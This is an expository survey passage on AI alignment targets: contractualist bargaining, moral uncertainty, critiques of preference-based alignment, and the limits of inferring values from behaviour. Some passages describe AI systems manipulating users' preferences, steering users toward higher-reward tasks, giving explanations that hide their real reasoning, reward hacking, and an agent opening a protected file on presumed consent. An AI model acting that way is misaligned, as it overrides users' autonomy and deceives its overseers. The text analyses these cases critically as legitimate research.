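Negotiation among everyone a system affects is slow and often impossible. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement that people would reach and put more effort into the approximation when the case calls for it. Their ideal is a contract that leaves every party better off than its best alternative, as fully informed bargainers with unlimited time would negotiate it. The shortcuts differ in how the system arrives at an agreement and in how much the agreement covers:

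| | One particular case | Weights for each person's welfare | A rule for many cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People bargain | Direct negotiation | Health bodies that divide scarce resources | Legislatures |
| The system models a bargain | Virtual bargaining: simulate what each party would accept | Implied valuation: infer how much weight an act seems to give each person | Universalisation: imagine a world in which everyone follows the rule |
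| The system reuses earlier results | Precedents | Stored welfare weights | Stored rules |

Real bargaining matters most in new situations where many parties need a definite settlement. Stored rules suit the familiar cases they were made for, and virtual bargaining suits unusual, high-stakes cases. Stored weights are useful when negotiation would take too much effort and adding up weighted welfare would give nearly the same answer. Levine and colleagues regard ordinary training on human judgements as a use of precedent, since the system finds the most similar case in its training data.

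They also suggest a formula for choosing among these methods. If method $m$ leads to arrangement $x_m$ at a cost of $C(m, x_m)$, the system picks the method that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is each person's gain over not cooperating. In the reservoir example, with a fallback of 0, a stored rule of leaving things alone gives a product of 64 at almost no cost, and a simulated bargain would find Moderate, at 105. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than 41. But if the fishers' values are tripled, the limit rises to 123, although nothing about the fishers has changed. Subtracting a cost from the product gives up Nash's independence from the units, so the designers again need a common scale.

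Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving language models different instructions. Their main test had 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, cannot be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule and simulating a bargain lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone involved benefits if the agent breaks the rule. Models told to follow rules used little computation and often failed the hard cases. Models told to simulate a bargain answered nearly all cases correctly but produced the most text. Models told to choose the method first used an intermediate amount of computation and still had high accuracy. The benefit of choosing first was clearest for the smallest model, o4-mini.

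These results show that prompts can change how much effort a model puts into such a decision. They provide little evidence about whether its decisions are fair. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the outcome of an ideal bargain as the standard, so a model that simulates a bargain well will score well by definition.

### Which agreements people prefer

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked whether people's own judgements of fair compromise fit the sum or the product. Participants in the United States saw three health-care proposals that affected three groups of equal size, and chose the "best compromise". The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, lower costs or more years of life. In one scenario, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

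| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | \$51 | \$1 | \$1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | \$1 | \$101 | \$101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | \$51 | \$51 | \$51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. Moore and colleagues used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, and collected 216 responses from 102 participants in each of four conditions. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts whose area represented the sum, three-dimensional charts whose volume represented the product, or both.

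| Charts shown | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

Participants preferred the product most strongly with the charts designed to favour the sum, so the charts probably did not cause this preference. They also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to maximising the position of the worst-off group.

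Asking for the best "compromise", though, may have encouraged people to look for a middle option, and asking for the best policy might have produced a different result. No group ever received less than 1, so the study did not test the product where it is most fragile. The two rules also usually agree. They differed in about 1.5 per cent of cases (1,521 of nearly 99,000) from Value Kaleidoscope, a data set of everyday moral dilemmas, and in under 1 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars.

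*Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tests Rawls's thought experiment empirically. In five studies with 2,508 participants in total, people chose whether an AI assistant helping their group should maximise the group's total or prioritise its worst-off members. People who did not know their own position in the group chose to prioritise the worst off more often than those who knew it. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to keep to it after learning their position, even when changing would have benefited them. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference.

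This supports Rawls against Harsanyi, whose impartial observer would maximise the total. It does not conflict with the results of Moore and colleagues, since participants had no option that corresponded to the product. The choice between these rules matters for the water authority because, on the recorded values, giving priority to the worst off leads to No change, maximising the product leads to Moderate, and maximising the total leads to Extreme.

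### Moral theories as the parties

A designer may be unsure which of these rules is right, and so may the public. Some philosophers treat this as a problem of the same form, with moral theories in place of people. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, set out the standard framework, which comes from the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Each theory $t$ gives each act $a$ a score $t(a)$, called its choiceworthiness. Each theory also has a credence $c(t)$, which is either someone's degree of confidence in it or the share of the population that supports it. The credences add up to 1. The most common decision rule is to choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

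$$\sum_t c(t)\,t(a).$$

This has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, and the same difficulty with units. Suppose the authority has a credence of 0.55 in a theory that ranks plans by total welfare, and 0.45 in one that ranks them by the level of the worst-off group. On the recorded values:

| Plan | Total welfare | Worst-off group | Expected score, raw | Expected score, normalised |
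|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 12 | 4 | 8.4 | −0.23 |
| Moderate | 15 | 3 | 9.6 | 0.18 |
| Extreme | 18 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.06 |

The raw scores favour Extreme, partly because totals vary more between plans than the worst-off group's level does. Variance normalisation stops a theory from gaining influence just because its scores vary more. For each theory, the authority subtracts the average score across the plans and divides by the standard deviation, so every theory's scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Moderate wins on the normalised scores.

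Here the correction also protects against the wrong entry, but only because the credences are close. With a credence above about 0.59 in total welfare, the normalised scores favour Extreme too. Normalised scores also depend on which options are listed. Adding the plan from the previous section that would ruin the farmers changes the scales enough to make Extreme the winner, even though both theories rank that plan last by a wide margin.

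#### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that people who are uncertain between moral theories should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The delegates can bargain and trade votes. Under simple majority rule, delegates who held 55 of 100 seats for one theory would have no reason to negotiate. Bostrom therefore supposed that the delegates believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes always wins.

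With 55 delegates for total welfare and 45 for the worst-off group, voting without a deal appears to give Extreme a 55 per cent chance and No change a 45 per cent chance. The two blocs' expected scores, each measured by the bloc's own theory, are then 15.3 and 1.8. If they agree to cast 75 votes for Moderate and 25 for Extreme, these scores rise to 15.75 and 2.25. This deal is the Nash solution for the two blocs, and it makes Moderate the winner. Under the same bargaining rule, Moderate would win until total welfare had 70 per cent of the delegates, a higher threshold than with normalised scores.

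The result depends on how designers model the bargaining, which the parliament metaphor does not specify. According to Moore and colleagues, Toby Newberry and Toby Ord think the Nash product captures many of the virtues of their own version, while Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt prefer the sum because they find the product too conservative.

#### Fanaticism

An approach is fanatical if a theory with very low credence can determine the choice by assigning enormous values to the outcomes. Suppose the authority gives 1 per cent credence to a theory on which taming a river is worth 1,000 points and nothing else matters, and reduces its other credences in proportion. Even with the town's entry corrected, the raw expected score is then about 15.4 for Extreme and 9.5 for Moderate. Normalisation prevents this, since a theory with 1 per cent credence can shift the gap between any two of the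 three plans by at most about 0.02.

Normalisation does not work for a theory that gives a forbidden act $-\infty$, because such scores have no finite variance. The parliament can include that theory, since the theory's delegates need only say which deals they would accept. One delegate in a hundred has little power, but one who cares only about rivers can trade away every other vote for influence over this vote.

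### Which theories to include and how much they count

A moral theory left out of the bargaining has no influence, however strong the case for it. Neither theory in the example gives the river any value of its own, so bargaining between them will not protect it. This resembles the problem of missing hypotheses in assistance games, but the omission is harder to detect because moral theories make few predictions that could reveal it. Including every theory that anyone has held would give influence to cruel ones, so designers need a standard for choosing which to include.

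Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine one possible standard for selecting moral theories. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if natural selection gave people a value because it helped their ancestors reproduce, this casts doubt on whether the value tracks any moral truth. A preference for one's own group over outsiders is one example. Dale and Saad argue that such arguments constrain solutions to the alignment problem but also create obstacles to implementing them. One difficulty in using these arguments to select theories is that they can cast doubt on too many values, since evolution also shaped people's concern for their children and their aversion to pain.

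Gabriel thinks a fair process should cope with widespread moral error, because earlier societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing so too. That is a reason to include unpopular theories. But he objects that the parliament does not solve the political problem, because anyone who uses it must still justify the result to people who would assign different credences.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also vary with the circumstances and even with the act being considered. For example, a survey may show strong support for judging acts by their consequences, but a robot with little computing power may predict consequences badly.

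In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade can save either scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, has a credence of 0.6 and scores the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in familiar cases and calculates consequences in new ones, has a credence of 0.4 and scores the rooms 4 and 3, respectively. The expected scores are 2.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right.

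Szabo and Modgil then multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its verdict depends on predicting consequences, and rescale each room's credences to add up to 1. Both theories depend on predictions for the left room, so its credences stay the same. For the right room, only act utilitarianism depends on them, so its credence falls to about 0.13 and the other theory's rises to 0.87. The right room's score becomes 2.61, and the robot goes there, although both theories rank the left room higher.

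They prove that a broad class of methods can violate the weak Pareto principle in this way. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which women can have a higher admission rate than men in every department of a university but a lower rate overall, because more of them apply to the most selective departments. They think this shows the limits of methods that ignore context, rather than a defect in their own.

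The violation seems more serious than that, because when each act has its own credences, an arbitrary zero point can determine who gets rescued. Subtracting 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but the left room then scores 1 and the right room 0, so the robot goes left. Such a shift could never change the decision if both acts shared a single set of credences. Designers could avoid this problem by treating a bad forecast as uncertainty about the facts, which changes a theory's scores for each act but not the credence in the theory.

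### Who takes part, and on what terms

Any bargain depends on who counts as a party. If Moderate would flood a village that nobody recorded, the three groups can agree to it without considering the village. Animals and future people cannot bargain, so someone has to represent them. The outcome also depends on how designers divide people into groups. If the fishers count as three groups with identical values instead of one, No change wins with a product of 1,024, compared with 945 for Moderate. Counting individuals instead of groups would give larger populations more weight, which may or may not be fair.

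Bargaining also rewards people who can do well without an agreement, or can make others do badly. Suppose the farmers can dig their own channel if talks fail, which would leave them with 6 points, the town with 2 and the fishers with 1. The fishers refused Moderate when the alternative was the present state, but they now gain 2 points by accepting it, because the threat has made their alternative worse. The plan is no fairer than before. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion, but designers would then have to decide which fallbacks are coercive, which requires a view of what people are entitled to before they bargain.

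Rawls's veil removes this advantage because people who do not know their position cannot exploit it. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest a version of resource-rational contractualism centred on impartial deliberation. This would be closer to Rawls and Scanlon than a bargain for mutual benefit is, but harder to formalise, because Nash's formula has no term for reasons that others ought to accept.

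The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract does not bind anyone. A contractualist can reply that an imagined agreement shows which principles are justifiable, even if it creates no obligation. That reply works better for principles than for permission to use someone's property or override their decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes fair standards from legitimate ones, and argues that systems that exercise power over people need standards that are both. Voting or negotiation can provide a legitimacy that correctly predicting how people would have voted cannot.

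The prediction may also be wrong. In the protected-file example, the agent opens the file because it believes the collaborator would consent. An agent that wants the file for its task has an incentive to believe this, and the collaborator is not there to correct it. Levine and colleagues give a safer example, in which a town bans noise after 10 pm but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. That exception relies on consent the neighbours have actually given.

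Moore and colleagues found some evidence that models can misjudge compromises. GPT-4, the best model they tested, also preferred the product when the two rules disagreed. But in the scenarios built from three fixed amounts, when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. People shown charts chose it 64 to 76 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but even a model that calculates perfectly would reproduce the errors in its information about each party. A simulated town based on the authority's records would accept the Extreme plan with compensation, while the real town could point out that the records left out its drinking water.

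## Rejecting preferences as the target of alignment

Sums, votes and bargains all start from people's preferences and combine them in different ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, rejects that starting point and calls the view behind it "preferentist". The paper argues that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but that satisfying them should not be a system's goal.

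The preferentist view is common. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, most of the 94 papers it analysed do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The sample may overstate how common the view is, because it was drawn from papers that cite at least one of four influential works, including the one that introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences.

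### Four claims about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* attacks four claims:

- Rational choice as description: people act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
- Expected utility as a norm: rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
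- Preference matching: a system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- Preference aggregation: a system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

As a description of how people choose, rational choice theory misses their systematic departures from it, such as choosing differently when the same options are worded differently. Reward functions are also poorly suited to values that extend over time. Whether an act keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier, and a reward for the current step can reflect that only if the designers included the promise in the state description.

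The paper's deeper objection is that preferences derive from more basic reasons. A preference records only that one option ranks above another, but people choose using concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. Philosophers call these concepts "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. The paper suggests modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by each concept, weighs the evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. A record of the decision alone omits the first two stages, so it is a poor guide to what the person would want in a new situation.

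The paper makes the same objection as Neth, that expected utility theory gives no guidance on which preferences are acceptable. The theory may also be too demanding. The paper cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the theory's axioms. The paper also denies that rationality requires complete preferences.

The paper argues against preference matching on the grounds that most recorded preferences are judgements about a particular task. An annotator who compares two answers for how well they follow instructions is not stating what she wants from life. A reward model trained on her judgements may work well for that task but is unlikely to represent her preferences across different situations.

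Aggregation adds the risk of combining the wrong judgements. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Their combined answers may measure enjoyment, but they do not establish that the model should reproduce the stories, given the legal and moral considerations. If most annotators fail to notice antisemitic tropes, a majority label of "harmless" will be wrong, and it may be better to ask the people whom such content harms. The paper also argues that a single system optimising humanity's combined preferences would face the same computational problems as central planning, and that no developer would have an incentive to build it. These two objections do not apply to combining preferences on a smaller scale, as the water authority does.

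### Incommensurable values and incomplete preferences

Values are incommensurable when no common scale can rank them against each other. In one of the paper's examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap.

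It is tempting to treat a gap as indifference, but the small-improvement argument gives a reason not to. Suppose Ana faces this choice.

1. She does not prefer staying to moving, or moving to staying.
2. She prefers staying with an extra \$100 a year to staying without it.
3. If she were indifferent between staying and moving, she would therefore have to prefer staying with the extra \$100 to moving.
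4. She has no such preference, because \$100 is too little to settle the matter.
5. So she is not indifferent between staying and moving.

Ana neither prefers one of the two options nor is indifferent between them. This violates completeness, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so no single utility function can represent her attitudes.

One could object that one option is better by Ana's own standards, but she doesn't know which. Similarly, adding a gram to one of two heavy sacks doesn't reveal which is heavier, though one may well be. The argument is therefore most convincing when Ana already knows a lot about both lives and expects that more facts wouldn't help her choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites empirical work from 2019 and 2023 as showing that people have incomplete preferences.

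The usual defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Ana can stay with the extra \$100 a year, but she has no preference between that and moving, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between moving and staying without the money, so she swaps again and has lost \$100 a year for nothing. The paper cites Thornley's answer that Ana can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. She then makes the first swap but not the second. Some decision theorists think it is irrational for her choice to depend on her past as well as on the options ahead, but this seems a minor drawback for a machine that can record what it has turned down.

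A preferentist can accept all of this and replace the single utility function with a set $U$ of them. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when

$$u(x) > u(y) \quad \text{for every } u \in U.$$

One function in Ana's set might give staying 50 and moving 60, and another might give staying 60 and moving 50, with both adding 1 for the \$100. Both functions rank staying with the money above staying without it, but the first ranks moving above both options and the second ranks it below both, so the set reproduces her attitudes exactly. The small-improvement argument therefore rules out a single complete ranking but not every representation of preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself recommends related tools, such as utilities that are intervals or lists of numbers.

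The same device can represent doubt about interpersonal comparisons, such as the multiplier $m$ for the fishers' values in the water authority's choice. If the authority accepts every multiplier from 1 to 5 as reasonable, each plan has the highest recorded total somewhere in that range. No plan beats another at every $m$, so the system reports a hard choice instead of building Extreme. With the town's entry corrected, Extreme totals 10 and loses to both other plans at every $m$. But if the authority accepts only multipliers from 1 to 1.5, Extreme has the highest total at every $m$ on the original records. A wide range protects against the wrong entry, but it also leaves more decisions to people.

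### Preferences that the system itself changes

Sets of utility functions do not help much when a system can change what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to this case. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that represents the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every $\theta$ that the person could come to have.

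In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further showings at 100. If showing nothing is worth 0, three showings have these values:

| Values used to judge all three showings | Total |
|---|---|
| Those Bob has at the start | −300 |
| Those Bob has just before each showing | 100 |
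| Those Bob has at the end | 300 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement implicitly pursue this objective. They compare RLHF for language models to judging by a person's final values, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Judged by Bob's final values, even a single showing is worthwhile.

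Using Bob's initial values prevents the conversion, but if Bob had started out believing the theories, the same objective would keep him a believer even if he later began to change his mind. Serving people's initial values can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

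Neither more data about Bob nor the mathematics can settle which total to use. The example already assumes complete knowledge of his reactions. The numbers could also be the same if the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that a beginner hates and later loves, yet many people would approve of the system's influence in that case. In the notation used for robustness, the loss is undefined until someone decides which of Bob's possible value functions counts as $f$.

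Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to hold. In their example of a person called Bob, that permits only doing nothing. Having the system optimize only one step ahead does not remove the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help friends whose values are changing, even without a general theory of how to do it.

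### Standards fitted to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards, as contractualists recommend. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, without presuming to know the user's preferences in every situation. When the user faces a choice like Ana's, it should help her understand the options and stay neutral about which is better. It should also let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to help her harm others.

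This standard would forbid converting Bob, whichever version of him has the right values. But it requires distinguishing manipulation from legitimate influence, which the paper acknowledges is hard.

If designers build role standards into a system by giving it a different reward function for each context, the system may try to influence which context it is in. Suppose an assistant expects a reward of 9 for summarising an article and 4 for completing a tax return. If it maximises its total reward, it gains 5 by persuading a user who wants a tax return completed to ask for a summary instead. The paper's remedy is to make the assistant's preferences complete only within a given sequence of contexts. The assistant would try to complete the tax return well when asked to, but would have no preference between the user asking for that and asking for a summary. This adapts Thornley's idea of using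 incomplete preferences to make machines safe to shut down, but according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to engineer it at scale.

A role standard can also protect against errors in stated preferences. If a public water manager's job includes checking how every plan affects drinking water, the manager will discover the problem with Extreme even though the town forgot to mention it.

### Recording reasons and norms

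Another proposal keeps people's values as the target but records more about them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone may put work before family out of ambition or under social pressure, and their preference ranking is the same in both cases. Rankings also omit the reasons people give each other. One group may defend free speech because it supports democratic debate, while another wants limits on it to protect people's dignity. Rankings reduce this disagreement to a difference in taste, with no reasons to debate.

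Writing values down as text, as developers do in lists of principles called constitutions, keeps some of the reasons behind them but gives those reasons no reliable structure. If a student asks a system told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction alone does not determine whether helping means giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Values written as text can also include political slogans.

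Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. A model might exclude criteria that matter only as a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. It might require a norm to be based in a community's actual practice, or to serve some function such as cooperation. It might also record when one value improves on others. For example, honesty and tact can conflict, and respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority.

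They give Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, as a working example. Participants discuss with a language model how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview records what they would attend to in choosing a good answer, such as whether it is kind or supportive, instead of whether they are "pro-life" or "pro-choice". This can reveal agreement that a vote on the recommendation would hide. But two people who both attend to kindness may still disagree about what to tell her, so some of the original conflict can return when the system has to answer.

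The "full stack" in the title covers institutions as well as AI systems. A company measures a user's wish for meaningful connection by counting daily active users, and its investors measure it by quarterly revenue. Each step uses a cruder proxy for the original value, so Edelman and colleagues want to align both the systems and the institutions with values that keep their meaning from one level to the next.

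### Alignment as a relation between principals and agents

LaCroix treats alignment as a problem of delegation and moves further from the search for a correct target. Economists distinguish several kinds of unequal information. A principal may be unable to observe what an agent does, or to judge its abilities before hiring it. Even actions that both can observe may be impossible to prove to a court or regulator.

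In predictive policing, biased proxies, hidden information and unequal power reinforce one another. Past arrests are a biased proxy for crime, and using them also hides relevant information from developers, the police and the public. The communities most affected have the least power to correct the system, and replacing the proxy would not change that. LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and that institutions have to keep managing its alignment.

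This account draws attention to whether people can still correct an error, which most theories of value leave out. But it still needs a target. LaCroix defines the problem in terms of the principals' "true objective", and someone has to decide whether that consists of their preferences, their interests or a set of norms.

### Whether every fixed specification fails

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a broader claim. He argues that no fixed formal statement of values, whether it is a reward function or a list of principles, is enough for alignment that stays reliable as systems become more capable. He gives three reasons:

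- Facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose.
- Values are plural and often incommensurable.
- AI systems change the world, so the concepts in an old specification stop fitting it.

Spizzirri thinks these problems are worse in combination, because the known remedy for each depends on something that another one denies.

Spizzirri's argument from pluralism relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, no utility function can represent them completely, because a utility function ranks every pair of outcomes. But a set of utility functions can leave pairs unranked, and it is also a fixed formal object. Spizzirri concedes that a Pareto frontier can represent plural values, but objects that to act, a system must still choose one option from the frontier by using a hidden weighting,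 picking arbitrarily or asking a person every time.

That does not show that every fixed specification fails. Ana has to live somewhere, but she can decide by tossing a coin without committing herself to an exchange rate between freedom and security. A machine could follow a fixed rule that refers important choices to people and settles trivial ones at random. If it always broke ties in the same direction, it would in effect have a complete ranking. Spizzirri acknowledges that the difficulty also applies to the open-ended systems he prefers. Pluralism therefore rules out a single complete ranking, but it gives no special reason to reject fixed specifications.

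His argument from change does give such a reason. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. These explanations still meet the old standard, because its designers had no need to distinguish them from honest ones when they wrote it. This would be a problem even if transparency were the only value. Spizzirri blames "closure", the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs. In his view, regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. He wants systems that revise their objectives and concepts through continuing interaction with people, though he accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor.

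Spizzirri admits that people could manipulate an open system, that its values might drift, and that checking it would be at least as hard as checking a fixed one. Bob's case adds the risk that a system that revises its values in response to people it has influenced may end up learning from its own influence. To prevent this, designers need a standard for legitimate change, and they must decide whether the system may revise that standard too.

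### Errors in norms and the evidence so far

Someone has to state and rank norms. A water manager may have duties to protect drinking water and to keep farms supplied, which can conflict in a dry year. If the groups disagree about which duty comes first, they have to vote or bargain, based on their preferences about standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that people will agree on norms more easily than on a scale for ranking all consequences. That is plausible for broad norms, but the agreement on AI ethics principles that Gabriel describes weakened once people had to interpret them.

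Role standards can also be wrong. If the manager's standard covers farms and drinking water but omits fish, a system that optimises it will tend to sacrifice the fishers' interests, just as a system with an incomplete reward function would. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that RLHF already aligns models with role standards, because annotators judge answers for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If so, the known cases of reward hacking in these models are failures of learned role standards, and describing the target differently does not prevent them.

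There is little evidence that the alternatives are more robust. Carroll and colleagues show with theorems and small constructed examples that assuming fixed preferences can lead to harmful influence. This is a reason to look for another target, but it does not test role standards. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Moral Graph Elicitation may keep slogans out of the values it collects, but that does not show that it would limit the damage once a system optimises those values. Spizzirri cites a 2025 finding by Lynch and colleagues that models given tools and autonomy misbehave far more often than ordinary evaluations suggest. This supports his warning that good behaviour in training may not last, but it does not compare fixed specifications with open ones.

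Limited scope may be the best-supported protection in these proposals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a narrow tool with a badly learned reward function can still cause harm, but will not reliably produce unintended effects far beyond its task. Designers who regard preferences as the right target can limit a system's scope in the same way.

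## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour

A machine that learns its target from people, whether a set of preferences or a role standard, must infer what people value from what they do. Reward learning and assistance games both rely on this inference. But behaviour depends on what people want and on how they pursue it, and nobody observes the two separately.

### Three explanations of one choice

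*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For any policy, every reward function belongs to a pair that fits, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

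Suppose the town in the reservoir example has to choose between the Moderate and Extreme plans, and picks Moderate. At least three pairs fit this choice:

| Explanation | Value of Moderate | Value of Extreme | How the town chooses | What a machine serving the town would build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 0 | Takes what it values most | Moderate |
| Anti-rational | −5 | 0 | Takes what it values least | Extreme |
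| Habit | 0 | 0 | Always takes the smaller project | Either |

Further observations may rule out this particular habit, but not the anti-rational explanation. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pairs $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ predict the same behaviour in every situation. A more elaborate habit that lists what the town does in each situation also fits every observation.

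A wrong guess about the reward function can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. Observing behaviour cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

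When several theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by measuring the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest description of the town's behaviour takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that together produce this behaviour must take nearly as many bits to describe, because adding a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") to their description gives a description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is close to this minimum, since it needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more bits to state that the town values nothing.

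The pair of planner and reward function that people would recognise as correct probably takes more information to describe, because it has to specify how strongly each bias operates. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that judgements about what counts as a mistake add information that the behaviour does not contain, because they vary between cultures and even for the same person on different occasions.

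The argument is somewhat weaker against the anti-rational pair, which differs from the correct one by only a few bits. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the anti-rational pair about a thousand times less probable. But simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it did for proxies, and the anti-rational pair could be simpler in another language. Simplicity therefore gives no principled reason to prefer a person's values to their exact opposite.

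Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They point out that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. The result shows that values cannot be learned from behaviour without any assumptions, but no practical method attempts this. It does not establish how accurate the assumptions have to be.

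### The noisy-rational model

The standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which the first section introduced for sequences of actions. For a single choice between $x$ and $y$, it gives

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(x) - R(y))}}.$$

If the town values Moderate at 5 and Extreme at 0, and $\beta = 0.5$, it picks Moderate about 92 per cent of the time. An algorithm can use how often the town picks each option to infer its values, because the logarithm of the odds of picking Moderate equals $\beta$ times the difference in value. The model requires $\beta$ to be positive, which excludes the anti-rational explanation that the town tends to pick the option it values less.

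An algorithm that wrongly assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a difference of 2.5 instead of 5. This is harmless for one person because every difference shrinks by the same factor. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that errors in $\beta$ never change how the inferred reward ranks policies. With several people, the error matters. If the farmers' true $\beta$ is 1 and the algorithm assumes 1 for everyone, it correctly infers that the farmers gain 3 points from Extreme over Moderate, but it infers that the town loses 2.5 points instead of 5. It therefore finds a combined gain of 0.5 points for the two groups, when they actually lose 2.

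The model also treats mistakes as random, so an algorithm that uses it draws the same wrong conclusion about a smoker who is trying to quit as one that assumes optimal choice. More data only make the algorithm more confident in that conclusion.

### Small errors in the model of choice

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how large an error a small mistake in the model can cause in the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward that far from the true one may be no better than an unrelated one.

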